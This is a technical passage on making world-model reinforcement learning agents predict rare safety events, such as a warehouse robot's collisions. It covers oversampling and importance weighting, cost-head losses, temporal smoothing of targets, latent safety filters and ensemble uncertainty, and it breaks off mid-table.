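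Selecting steps by the situation that precedes the outcome avoids the bias without such weights. If w depends only on the state s and action a, it is the same for every possible next state and cancels in the formula above, so p′ = p. Suppose sharp turns on wet floors make up 2% of the robot's steps. Drawing half of the training data from these turns, whether or not the robot slipped, raises the share of slips 25-fold, from 0.02% to 0.5%, and the model still learns that 1% of the turns end in a slip. However, the model must be able to observe the situation, and the designer must know in advance that wet floors are dangerous.

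The designer can also weight only the cost loss. The prior then learns from the natural mix of outcomes, and the cost head needs only the base-rate correction. The gradient of the cost loss also reaches the encoder and the recurrent network, so the extra weight may help the latent state retain details such as the forklift's forks. But even a better cost head cannot predict a slip in a rollout if the prior never generates one.

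| Method | Slip probability the transition model learns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling slips 20-fold, with no correction | 17% | Rollouts contain far too many slips |
| Oversampling slips, with full importance weights | 1% | Slips have no more total influence than under uniform sampling |
| Oversampling wet turns, whatever the outcome | 1% | The designer has to recognise the dangerous situation |
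| Higher weight on slips in the cost loss only | 1% | The prior gets no extra training on slips |

For the robot, a reasonable starting point is to oversample risky situations moderately, weight collisions more heavily in the cost loss, and then correct the cost head's probabilities. The prior then trains on more examples of dangerous turns without learning to predict that most of them end in collisions.

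Nguyen and Lee's class weights depend on how the episode ended, so they also select by outcome. The weights apply to predictions of the reward and the end of the episode, including predictions several steps ahead, but not to the divergence between posterior and prior. This limits the distortion but may not remove it, because the multi-step predictions also train the network that produces the imagined states.

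### Deliberate pessimism

Leaving the probabilities too high can make the robot choose the more dangerous of two routes, because oversampling inflates small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. Suppose one route has a single step with a 50% collision risk, and another has 15 steps with a 1% risk each. The expected number of collisions is 0.5 on the first route and 0.15 on the second. If collisions are oversampled 20-fold and the predictions aren't corrected, these numbers become 0.95 and 2.5, so a robot that minimises the predicted number of collisions takes the first route.

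Too much pessimism can also stop the robot from doing its job. One planner in Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer scales a plan's average predicted cost up to a whole episode and compares the result with a limit of 2. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the average must stay below 0.002 per step. An uncorrected head that predicts 0.1 everywhere would give every plan a scaled cost of 100. When too few plans meet the limit, the planner ranks them all by predicted cost and ignores reward. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 rather than zero in their vision tasks because even small positive predictions in safe states could otherwise rule out every plan.

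Inflated probabilities are acceptable in an alarm whose threshold the designer sets on validation data, because only the ranking of the steps matters. They may also be acceptable if the response to a predicted collision is always safe and causes little disruption, such as slowing down in an empty aisle. They are a bad idea if the agent has to compare several risks, or if stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway. If the designer wants some pessimism, it is better to correct the probabilities first and then add a margin, for example by tripling the expected penalty calculated from them. The designer then knows how large the margin is and can change it.

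### Noise and priority by error

Prioritizing by error also oversamples events that the model cannot predict. If a worker steps out from a particular corner half the time, and nothing in the camera image shows when, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 nats there. A collision that the model already predicts well might have a loss of 0.01. The program therefore keeps sampling the corner, although the model has nothing more to learn from it.

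Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that noisy rewards make the temporal-difference error a poor guide. They warn that always picking the steps with the largest errors concentrates training on a small part of the data, which can cause overfitting. Random selection reduces the problem, and so does ranking the steps by error while ignoring how large the errors are. Ideally, the priority would measure how much the model can still learn from a step. One possible measure is how far the loss has fallen since the program last used that step.

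Prioritizing examples by error also selects them by outcome, because a surprising result has a larger loss than an expected one. If the model correctly predicts a 1% chance of slipping, its loss is 4.6 nats when the robot slips and 0.01 when it doesn't. The program therefore draws slips more often than they occur, and the model's estimate rises, which reduces the loss on slips. If this prediction is the only source of loss and the priority is the loss to the power 0.7, the estimate settles at about 9% unless importance weights correct for the oversampling.

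Kauvar and colleagues tested their method against noise by showing a simulated walking robot a random background image at every step. The method performed as well as uniform sampling. This is reassuring, but the noise affected every step, so it gave little basis for sampling some steps more than others. A harder test would confine the noise to one place, such as a warehouse aisle with a flickering lamp.

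### Evidence from world models and model-free agents

Most tests of these methods measure something other than the prediction of a safety event:

| Work | Learner | Data with more influence | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | World model | Unsafe steps, in the cost loss | The agent's cost |
| Nguyen and Lee | World model | Rare episode outcomes, and new or poorly predicted steps | Win rate and score |
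| Kauvar and colleagues | World model | New or poorly predicted steps | Contact with a new object, prediction error and score |
| Kompella and colleagues | Model-free | Steps leading up to chosen events | Reward and, in one racing test, leaving the track |
| Schaul and colleagues | Model-free | Steps with large value errors | Game score |

SafeDreamer provides the most direct evidence because it combines a world model with a safety event. Huang and colleagues varied the weight on unsafe steps in the cost loss and trained the agent on two simulated navigation tasks with hazards, using one million steps for the easier task and two million for a version with more obstacles. The weight affected how the agent's cost changed during training, and they report that a higher weight might help reduce it. They hypothesise that the weight offsets the imbalance between safe and unsafe steps, so the cost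 model learns faster. Results on the harder task were similar, and they recommend tuning the weight for each environment.

This result has another possible explanation. A higher weight also makes the cost head overestimate risk, and the agent may incur less cost simply because it is more cautious. Comparing event recall at the same false-alarm rate would distinguish the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues measured only the agent's behaviour.

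Nguyen and Lee observed this imbalance during training. At first, wins were rare and the model learned slowly from them. Later, wins filled the buffer and the model rarely trained on losses, which they say could harm its ability to generalise. They responded by using the square-root weights and the two kinds of priority that Curious Replay combines. Their agent scored higher than an earlier world-model agent in all three test settings of one benchmark. In one setting, it scored 1.31, against 1.18 for the best earlier method. But they also changed the encoder and other parts of the model, and did not test the sampling and weighting separately, so the score is weak evidence for the effect of either.

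Kauvar and colleagues provide stronger evidence that sampling affects what a world model can simulate. Their agent explored an empty 3D arena for 500,000 steps before a magenta ball appeared. With uniform sampling, the world model was slow to learn to represent the ball, even though the agent observed it for tens of thousands of steps. With Curious Replay, the model learned to simulate the ball much sooner. The agent also touched the ball five times within 50,000 steps, more than six times as fast as with uniform sampling. They ran each method seven times.

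In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools, Curious Replay raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5 to 19.4. Prioritising only by model loss gave 17.3, and prioritising only rarely used steps gave 16.2. On 20 control tasks that did not change during training, the average score was 735 with Curious Replay and 740 without. Performance fell on some tasks that required swinging up a pole or pendulum, including one with sparse rewards. Collision costs are also sparse, so this result is a reason for caution when training on them.

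Like a collision, the ball is absent from most of the buffer at first, but it differs in that the agent can see it repeatedly once it has appeared. Curious Replay also gives new uneventful steps a very high priority, so a steady supply of them could crowd out old collisions. For the robot, combining Curious Replay with a fixed share for events would be safer.

Schaul and colleagues found that prioritised replay improved a model-free agent on 41 of 49 Atari games, which shows that the choice of replayed data can matter a good deal. However, their agent learned values from real transitions, and a method that improves value estimates may not improve a world model's predictions of collisions.

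### Keeping events as the policy improves

As the robot's collisions become rarer, new uneventful steps gradually replace the recorded collisions in the buffer. The cost head may then become worse at predicting collisions, the policy may gradually steer the robot closer to the shelves again, and the robot may need new collisions to relearn to avoid them.

Kompella and colleagues observed such a cycle in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic racing game. A model-free agent drove laps of about 1,200 steps and received a penalty for leaving the track. With uniform sampling, it drove cleanly for a while, then started cutting corners again. To prevent this, they created an event table for cases where the car left the track, returned, and stayed on it for two seconds. The table stored seven seconds of history for each case. They gave it 1% of the buffer and drew 1% of each batch from it.

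In the second half of training, 88.9% of the tested policies incurred no penalty with the event table, compared with 74.7% under uniform sampling. The worst run with the table left the track in 18% of tests, while the best run without it did so in 21%. The best laps with the table were about 0.15 seconds slower on average, out of about 114.5 seconds. A variation with a shorter history gave nearly the same penalty-free share, 86.9%. An event share of 1% can therefore be enough to counter forgetting, at least for a model-free agent in this game.

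Prioritised replay is less reliable for this purpose, because the program updates a step's priority only when it draws that step. A collision that the model once predicted well can keep a low priority even if the model now predicts it badly. In a grid game with spikes, Kompella and colleagues found that agents trained with either uniform or prioritised replay learned to finish from a slightly shifted starting point, then lost the ability as training continued. An agent trained with an event table for spikes kept improving.

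World models can also retain what they have learned if the data stays in the buffer. Kauvar and colleagues removed the ball from the arena after a million steps and continued training. The model's predictions of the ball did not get noticeably worse with either uniform sampling or Curious Replay. When they emptied a buffer as the ball disappeared, prediction error rose sharply.

The robot's program should therefore keep collisions in a separate buffer with its own capacity. A buffer of 50,000 steps holds about 780 sequences of 64 steps. At 50 collisions per million steps, that is enough to hold the collisions from about 15 million steps, while the main buffer covers only the latest million. If the program deleted the oldest sequences whenever the event buffer filled up, a run of similar scrapes could displace the only collision with a trolley. Reserving space for each type of collision avoids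 this. Within each type, the program can keep a random sample of all past incidents or remove near-duplicates first.

The buffer should store observations and actions rather than latent states, because the meaning of a latent state changes as the encoder learns. It should also keep some safe trips from the same situations, because keeping only the collisions would be another way of selecting data by outcome. If the program has kept every collision from ten million steps but only a tenth of the safe steps, each remaining safe step stands for ten, and the correction factor k has to be ten times as large. If the warehouse fits new brakes, the program should remove the old sequences or give the model the brake type as an input.

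## Designing the cost head and the state it reads

Sampling and weighting determine which steps influence the cost head. What the head learns from those steps depends on its target, its loss function and the latent state it reads.

### Why cost has its own head

If a designer omits the cost head and instead trains the reward head on the reward minus a penalty, r − βc, very different steps can have the same target. For example, if a delivery has a reward of 1 and a collision has a penalty βc of 1, a step on which the robot delivers a parcel and hits the packing table has a target of 0, the same as an uneventful step.

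A combined reward-and-cost head also requires the penalty β to stay fixed. In constrained training, β is a multiplier that changes as the agent learns. If it rises from 1 to 10, a combined head has to relearn the value of every collision. With separate heads, the program can multiply the predicted cost by the new β without retraining. The limit d applies to cost alone, so the program also needs a cost total separate from reward.

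Another option is to compute the cost from the reconstructed observation. Huang and colleagues did this in the SafeDreamer tasks that use a short list of measurements instead of camera images. This approach works if a simple rule can detect the event, such as "distance to the nearest obstacle is below zero". No such rule exists for a 64 × 64 image of a warehouse aisle, so the model has to learn the cost.

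The evidence that separating cost from reward helps is indirect. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer had a much lower cost per episode than a model-free agent trained on a penalised reward, but the two agents differ in far more than the cost head.

### SafeDreamer's cost loss

SafeDreamer's cost head reads the whole latent state s, both h and z. Huang and colleagues train the world model on the loss

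$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \Big( \alpha_q D_{\text{KL}}\big[q_t \,\|\, \text{sg}(p_t)\big] + \alpha_p D_{\text{KL}}\big[\text{sg}(q_t) \,\|\, p_t\big] - \beta_o \ln O(o_t \mid s_t) - \beta_r \ln R(r_t \mid s_t) - \beta_c \ln C(c_t \mid s_t) \Big).$$

As before, q is the posterior, p is the prior, and α and β are fixed weights. The symbol sg marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. O, R and C are the probabilities that the heads assign to the recorded observation, reward and cost. Each cost arrives with the observation that follows the action, and by then the recurrent network has already included the action in h, so the cost head does not take the action as a separate input.

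The form of −ln C depends on the distribution the head outputs. It is the cross-entropy if the head outputs a single collision probability, and the squared error, apart from constants, if the head outputs a bell curve of fixed width. DreamerV3's reward head and SafeDreamer's critics use a more elaborate output called two-hot.

1. Compress the target with symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), so that a cost of 1 becomes 0.69.
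2. Divide the range from −20 to 20 into bins, and split the target between the two nearest ones. With bins at 0 and 1, a cost of 1 puts 31% on the lower bin and 69% on the upper.
3. Train the head to predict these shares with the cross-entropy.
4. To read out a value, average the bins by their predicted probabilities and undo the compression.

This output suits rewards of unknown size, but the read-out in step 4 understates rare costs. If the collision probability is p, a perfectly trained head predicts an average of p ln 2 on the compressed scale, and undoing the compression gives 2^p − 1. For a 1% risk, that is 0.0070 instead of 0.01, about 30% too low. Splitting and averaging on the original scale removes the bias. If cost is always 0 or 1, it is simpler for the head to output a probability.

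### How the cost loss shapes the latent state

The cost term also trains the encoder and the recurrent network. Suppose the head computes its log-odds as w · s + b and turns them into a probability p. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the latent state is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = (p - c)\, w .$$

If the head gives a real collision a probability of 1%, the gradient is −0.99w. The update changes the encoder so that similar images produce latent states further along w, where the head predicts a higher cost. The gradient also flows back through the recurrent network to earlier frames in the sequence. In SafeDreamer's 16-step sequences, only a collision in the last two steps has the full 14 steps of stopping time before it.

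However, the head trains on posterior states, which include the image taken at the moment of contact, so it can learn to recognize a collision from a shelf filling the whole view. With this shortcut, the earlier states don't need to contain any warning. The prior still has to predict the posterior at contact, but only the divergence term trains it to do so.

A designer can prevent the shortcut by also training the head on imagined states k steps ahead, using the recorded cost as the target, so that the gradient passes through the prior. Nguyen and Lee's agent similarly trains its reward predictions over several steps. But a sampled future can differ from the recorded one. If the real worker stepped out and the imagined one did not, the head is trained on an empty aisle labeled "collision".

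Huang and colleagues ran two ablations on the state that the cost head reads. When they removed the image reconstruction loss, the agent's reward rose more slowly and its cost did not fall. When they enlarged the stochastic part of the latent state, cost fell further. Both results concern real safety costs and suggest that the head depends heavily on a detailed latent state. But they judged both ablations by the agent's behaviour, which reconstruction can also affect through the reward head, the critics and the prior. They did not vary the cost head's size, output distribution or target.

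### What the head should predict

The same log of collisions can supply several kinds of target:

| Target | Useful when | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of cost on this step | Harm varies in size, such as impact energy | A few large costs can dominate training |
| Collision on this step, yes or no | All collisions count the same | Very few positive steps |
| Several event types, each with a severity | A scrape and an injury need different responses | Each type has fewer examples |
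| Time until the event | The robot needs to know how soon to brake | Most recordings end before any event |
| Event within the next k steps | An alarm needs advance warning | The label depends on what the old policy did next |

With several event types, the head outputs a probability pⱼ for each type j, and the expected cost is the sum of λⱼpⱼ, where λⱼ is the severity of type j. RaWMPC's event decoder has this form. The designer can change a severity without retraining and can measure recall separately for each type. Separate yes-or-no outputs work better than a single choice among types, because the robot can hit a trolley and a shelf on the same step. The robot's 500 collisions would split into 450 scrapes, 50 collisions with trolleys and none with people, which would at least show the designer that the data has no examples of the last type.

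Time to the event needs more care. If a recording ends after 30 steps without a collision, the time to collision is unknown, except that it is longer than 30 steps. Dropping such recordings would leave only those that ended badly. The head can instead predict, for each future step k, the probability λₖ of a collision at that step given that none has happened before. The loss is then

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \lambda_k - \sum_{j<k} \ln(1-\lambda_j) & \text{if the collision happens at step } k \\ -\sum_{j \le K} \ln(1-\lambda_j) & \text{if the recording ends after } K \text{ steps without one.} \end{cases}$$

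Recordings without a collision are still useful for training because they show that none occurred during the recorded steps. The outputs also convert easily into a warning. If λ, the predicted chance of a collision at a given step if none has occurred before it, is 2% at each of the next 14 steps, the chance of a collision during that time is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%.

A label for the next k steps provides more positive examples, but it depends on the behaviour of the policy that collected the data as well as the danger of the state. Suppose the old policy always braked one metre from a shelf. Every fast approach is then labelled "no collision", and the head learns that fast approaches are safe. It would not predict a collision when a new policy brakes too late. Including the planned actions in the input helps, as long as the data contain some late braking.

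Summing this label over a rollout can also overcount collisions. With k = 14, one collision produces 14 positive labels, so the rollout's total cost could be 14 instead of 1. A sensible arrangement is to train the policy on the current step's cost and a separate alarm head on the 14-step label. The alarm head's gradient may also help the latent state retain early signs of danger.

### Three losses on one missed collision

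Let p be the predicted collision probability and y the label, 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe step. Let p_y be the probability that the head gave to what really happened, which is p for a collision and 1 − p for a safe step. Three common losses are

$$\text{squared error} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{cross-entropy} = -\ln p_y, \qquad \text{focal loss} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \ln p_y .$$

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that is close to zero when the head is already right, so easy steps count for very little. Here its exponent γ is 2 and has nothing to do with the discount factor. For a head that outputs 1% on every step, the losses are:

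| Loss | One missed collision | One easy safe step | 1,999 easy safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy | 4.61 | 0.010 | 20.1 |
| Focal loss | 4.51 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |

Under cross-entropy, the safe steps together outweigh the collision. This is correct for a head that can't tell the steps apart, because 1% is twenty times the base rate. The collision outweighs all the safe steps together by a factor of more than 2,000 under focal loss.

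If the cost head converts log-odds into a probability, squared error gives it little gradient from collisions it confidently misses. The gradient with respect to the log-odds is 2(p − y)p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, so it nearly vanishes when p is close to zero. For a missed collision at p = 1%, its magnitude is about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. At p = 0.05%, the squared-error gradient is only about 0.001. A head with a linear output avoids this problem, but it can predict negative costs.

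Squared error and cross-entropy both have their minimum at the true probability, so with enough data they favour a calibrated head. Focal loss does not. If a step has true collision probability q, the output that minimises the expected focal loss satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\dfrac{p^2}{1-p} - 2p\ln(1-p)}{\dfrac{(1-p)^2}{p} - 2(1-p)\ln p} .$$

The resulting outputs lie much closer to 50% than the true probabilities:

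| True probability | Output under focal loss |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% |

A head that gave the base-rate output at every step would predict a total cost of about 0.87 for a 15-step rollout, instead of 0.0075. The single factor k that corrects for oversampling can't fix this because the error varies, with odds about 120 times too high in the top row of the table and 4 times too high at 10%. The program can apply the formula above to each output to recover q, or fit a correction on validation episodes. Focal loss preserves the ranking of the steps, so an alarm with a tuned threshold can use the uncorrected outputs. For costs that are summed to train the policy, cross-entropy is the safer default.

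### Collisions predicted one step late

The exact step of a collision is often hard to predict. A shelf corner may be below the camera's view, so that the frames before and after contact look almost the same. Suppose a collision happens on the middle of three steps:

| Prediction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| One step late | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
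| No collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A third on each step | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The late prediction is nearly right, but it has twice the loss of predicting nothing because it counts as a miss on step 2 and a false alarm on step 3. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) propose in *DreamSmooth* that this is why reward heads fail to predict sparse rewards, which are large but occur on only a few steps. They plotted DreamerV3's predictions on four tasks and found that it missed many of these rewards. In one task, a wheel loader dropped rocks into a truck, and the camera images did not show exactly when the rocks landed. But the head also missed most kinds of reward in Crafter, even though Crafter is deterministic and fully observable.

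The explanation is incomplete for squared error, because the head can spread the predicted cost over the possible steps. Predicting a third of the cost on each of three steps gives a lower loss than predicting zero, and it keeps the total correct. But the advantage shrinks as the timing becomes less certain. If the collision is equally likely on any of n steps, spreading the cost evenly gives a loss of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten steps, compared with 1 for predicting zero. Under absolute error, predicting zero is the best choice whenever no single step has a probability above one half.

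### Smoothing the target over time

The remedy in *DreamSmooth* is to spread each reward over neighbouring steps before training. Applied to cost, the new target is

$$\tilde c_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, c_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_i f_i = 1 .$$

A uniform three-step window turns the collision above into a cost of 1/3 on each of three steps. Predicting it one step late then gives a squared error of 0.22, and predicting no collision gives 0.33. With the nine-step window that Lee and colleagues used, the errors are 0.025 and 0.111, so a slightly late prediction is clearly better than none.

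Smoothing improved DreamerV3 on three of the four tasks with sparse rewards, and the model now predicted most of them. On standard benchmarks where rewards were easy to predict, performance stayed about the same. Lee and colleagues also changed other parts of the reward head's training to see whether the problem had a simpler cause:

| Change to DreamerV3 | Result |
|---|---|
| Draw a sequence with a sparse reward half of the time | Better than without oversampling, but slower to learn than with smoothing |
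| Enlarge the reward head from 4 layers of 768 units to as many as 6 layers of 1,280 | Almost no effect |
| Use squared or absolute error instead of two-hot | Rewards remained hard to predict, and absolute error did much worse |
| Add smoothing to each of the three losses | Better in all three cases |

Few other ablations isolate the head. These suggest that imbalance and blurred timing each cause part of the problem, while the size of the head matters little. Lee and colleagues ran the oversampling and loss tests on a single robot-arm task, with three runs each, and all their tests involved rewards rather than costs. Oversampling could matter more for costs, because collisions become rarer as an agent gets safer, whereas rewards become more frequent as it improves.

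Crafter was the exception. The agent played worse under the two symmetric kinds of smoothing, even though smoothing helped the reward head detect 15 of 19 achievements more often. Smoothing made the detection test somewhat easier, because a prediction only had to exceed half of the smoothed reward. Lee and colleagues suspect that false positives hurt the agent. A symmetric window places part of the reward before the achievement, so the head has to predict rewards that may never arrive. They tested this with one-sided windows, and the agent did best with the reward only on later steps, worse with the symmetric window, and worst with the reward only on earlier steps.

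For collisions, the choice is less obvious. Assigning cost to earlier steps can warn the robot, but that cost, like the label for the next k steps, depends on whether the old policy braked. Assigning cost to later steps avoids this problem, and Lee and colleagues prove that such smoothing, with a correction for discounting, leaves the best policy unchanged if the state includes the history.

Smoothing can miscount a collision that ends the episode. If it moves 30% of the cost to later steps, that 30% is lost. With symmetric windows, the code in *DreamSmooth* overcounts instead, because it repeats the last value beyond the end of the episode. With the nine-step window, a collision on the final step would count as 1.67 collisions. The designer should rescale the smoothed costs so that each collision still adds up to 1. Any alarm also needs a new threshold, because even a perfect prediction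 now peaks at 0.11.

### Hazards that cover a few pixels

A good target and loss do not help if the latent state omits the hazard. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu et al., 2023) studied how the image loss can outweigh the reward loss in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss, and multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made the agent learn considerably faster.

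To see what the model had learned, they trained two models on the same fixed set of recordings, one with the normal reward weight and one with a weight of 100. The task was to lift a lever with the arm. In one example, the arm failed to lift the lever. The model with the normal weight predicted that the lever moved with the arm, while the model with the higher weight correctly predicted that it stayed down. The first model's error resembles predicting that a robot will clear a shelf when it actually clips the corner.

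Removing the image loss altogether also worked badly, as it did in SafeDreamer. Rewards alone contain too little information to learn a good latent state quickly, so the two losses need a balance. *HarmonyDream* finds one automatically by giving each loss its own learned scale σ and minimising

$$\sum_i \Big( \frac{L_i}{\sigma_i} + \ln(1+\sigma_i) \Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ² = L(1 + σ), so the weight 1/σ decreases as the loss L grows. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the weight of a very small loss from becoming extremely large.

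The same method could also weight the robot's cost loss. If the image loss is 100 per step, its weight becomes about 0.01. The cost loss of 0.0043 gets a weight of about 15, compared with 233 without the 1. The cost loss therefore counts about 1,500 times as much relative to the image loss as it did before. This changes only the balance between the heads, so the designer still needs the weights on unsafe steps.

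Ma and colleagues report gains of 10 to 69 percentage points on visual robot tasks, with five runs per method. On an assembly task, the success rate rose above 90%, while unmodified DreamerV2 learned no useful policy. The method helped little where the important objects were large and clear, and most where small objects mattered or backgrounds were distracting. The forklift's forks pose a similar problem, but the experiments measured rewards and task success, not safety costs. The lever also affects the reward in every attempt, whereas the forks affect the cost only in the rare collisions that involve them.

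An auxiliary target can train the model on the forks more often. One such target is segmentation, in which an extra head labels every pixel with a class, such as floor, shelf, person or fork. If the forks are visible in 1% of the robot's million steps, that gives 10,000 labelled examples, even if the robot has hit them only twice. Simulators generate these labels automatically, but people or another model have to label real footage.

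Segmentation is also imbalanced, because the forks cover only 10 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.24% of the image. Giving fork pixels 50 times the normal weight raises their share of the total weight to about 11%. This weighting distorts the predicted probabilities, but that does little harm here because the policy never uses the segmentation head's output. The head's purpose is to make the latent state retain information about the forks. A single output for "obstacle present", like the one Kwon and colleagues added, takes less compute but does not record where the obstacle is.

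### Training on changes in the image

Labeling every hazard is expensive, and the designer may not have thought of them all. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates auxiliary targets automatically. In its Event-Aware World Model, an "event" is any marked change in a pixel or sensor reading, dangerous or not. For images, the program keeps a statistical model of each pixel's usual brightness and records a change when the new value doesn't fit. This filters out noise and gradual changes in lighting.

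An additional head predicts where these changes occur. For images, it trains with focal loss because most pixels do not change. The model also multiplies the loss on unchanged pixels by 1 − ω, with ω between 0 and 1. If 100 of 4,096 pixels change, setting ω = 0.9 raises their share of the total pixel weight from about 2.4% to 20%. If the number of changes indicates a scene break, the program switches off both mechanisms for that step and trains on the whole image as usual.

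In the warehouse, this method could help the model retain a worker who steps into the aisle, because her movement changes the image even though she covers few pixels. It is less promising for parked forks, because nearly the whole image changes when the robot drives. The forks then no longer stand out, and the program may treat the frame as a break in the scene. The method probably works best with a fixed camera, or after the program has corrected for the robot's own movement.

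Peng and colleagues report improvements over the original world models of 10% to 45% across several benchmarks and 55% in *Breakout*, where the agent has to follow a small ball. These scores on games and control tasks show that attention to change can help a world model learn a task, but they do not measure how well it predicts harmful events.

### Failure classifiers on a finished model

A designer can also train a failure classifier after the world model is complete, using the model's frozen latent states. This is convenient when the definition of failure changes. If the warehouse team decides that touching a glass door now counts as a failure, it can relabel its recordings and quickly retrain a small network. However, unlike a cost head trained with the world model, the classifier can't influence what information the latent state keeps.

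Such a classifier is the basis of a latent safety filter, a check that uses the world model to decide whether a proposed action could lead to failure. Recognising failure is not enough for this purpose. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.96 metres to stop. If it is half a metre from a worker and driving straight at her, it has not failed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. Let ℓ(s) be the classifier's output, with positive values for safe states and negative values for failures. For a model without randomness, the filter's value is

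$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ \ell(s),\; \max_a V(s') \Big\},$$

where s′ is the state that follows from action a. V is negative if the robot has already failed or if every available action eventually leads to failure. The state half a metre from the worker therefore gets a negative value as long as steering can't avoid her either.

The classifier needs labels only for failure itself, because the recursion computes the earlier warning from them. V also doesn't depend on what an old policy did, unlike the label for the next k steps. But errors in the classifier or the world model carry over into V. If the classifier misses the collision with a kneeling person, the recursion marks all the states leading up to it as safe. If the prior drops the worker during the rollout, even an accurate classifier will find no collision, because its input shows an empty aisle. Training the classifier on imagined as well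 as real states can help it classify imagined states that look unfamiliar, but it can't restore the missing worker.

### Risk labels without collisions

All of these targets except the automatic change targets and segmentation need recorded events. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can provide a risk label for any image. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to label recorded driving data. For each step, the model receives the front camera image and the car's speed, and returns a short explanation and a safety score between 0 and 1. The prompt describes points along the scale, from 1.0 for ideal conditions to 0.1 or less for critical ones.

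The world model learns to predict the vision-language model's score alongside the ordinary cost. It can then score imagined states, so policy training doesn't need the vision-language model. A low score weakens policy updates that would increase reward, while the cost still acts through the multiplier.

The main advantage is that every step gets a graded label. A stopped school bus with children crossing gets a low score even if no recorded car has ever hit a child there. In the warehouse, a person kneeling in the aisle could get a low score without any collision, a case missing from the cost data.

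The scores have weaknesses that recorded costs don't. The score, which Qu, Huang and colleagues call a safety probability, is the vision-language model's estimate and isn't based on accident counts. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that one such situation in ten ends in a crash, so the policy should not add up 1 minus the score as an expected cost. A single image also can't show whether a worker is walking towards the robot or away from it. And a vision-language model may miss forks at ankle height, just as the world model does. In simulation, the complete system was safer than the baselines and coped better when traffic density changed, but that doesn't establish how accurate the scores are. A designer could test whether the scores separate held-out collisions from ordinary steps, at the same false-alarm rate as the cost head.

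Measured quantities can also provide a graded label. The robot's log may contain its distance to the nearest object and the speed at which the gap is closing, which together give the time to collision. A risk measure could then be 0 when that time is three seconds or more and rise steadily to 1 at contact. Training a collision output p and a risk output ρ̂ together gives the loss

$$L = -\ln p_y + \beta_\rho\,(\hat\rho - \rho)^2 ,$$

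where ρ is the measured risk. A near miss adds almost nothing to the collision term if the head already predicts no collision, but it has a high value of ρ, so it still trains the latent state to represent the distance and speed of the other object.

The two outputs should stay separate. A near miss and a collision can both have a measured risk close to 1 just before they diverge, and the policy needs to know which actions lead to each. The measure also covers only hazards that the sensors detect. If the robot measures distance with a laser scanner 30 centimetres above the floor, forks at ankle height are below the beam, and driving into them is labelled as zero risk until the bumper trips.

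## Uncertainty estimates where data are missing

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty could flag unreliable predictions from the cost head about a hazard missing from the log, such as the person kneeling in the aisle. Such estimates usually come from training several models on the same data and measuring how far their predictions differ. Using this disagreement has helped in some experiments, but in one it may have made a simulated robot collide more often. The effect depends largely on what the models disagree about.

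### Ensembles of dynamics models

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. In a probabilistic ensemble, K networks start from different random weights, train on differently resampled copies of the data, and each predict a bell curve over the next state, with mean μₖ and variance σₖ². If the state is a single number, such as the robot's position along an aisle, the variance of the combined prediction is

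$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2 ,$$

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the randomness that the networks expect in the environment. The second is their disagreement, which serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If the networks expect the robot's position after a turn on a wet floor to vary by 3 centimetres, and their means differ by 4 centimetres, the total spread is 5 centimetres.

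Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, point out that ordinary rollouts mix the two. The program picks one network at random at each step, so disagreement between the networks adds randomness. Over 15 independent steps like the one above, the simulated position would spread by about 19 centimetres, compared with 12 from the floor alone. Their method, Infoprop, combines the networks' predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. It removes as much of the disagreement as it can from the simulated states and keeps a running total of the information lost to the disagreement.

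Five complete world models are expensive to train for camera images. A common shortcut is to train one and add a small ensemble that predicts its next latent state. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, take this route and measure disagreement between the predicted distributions p₁ to p_K as

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

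The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero, even if that distribution is wide. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

### Five cost heads

An ensemble can also consist of cost heads. Let ĉₖ be the collision probability from head k. The average, the disagreement and a penalised cost are

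$$\bar c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat c_k, \qquad u_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\hat c_k - \bar c)^2}, \qquad \tilde c = \bar c + \kappa\, u_c ,$$

where the coefficient κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Three sets of outputs show what this formula can and cannot do:

| Outputs of the five heads | Average | Disagreement | Penalised cost, κ = 1 | Penalised cost, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
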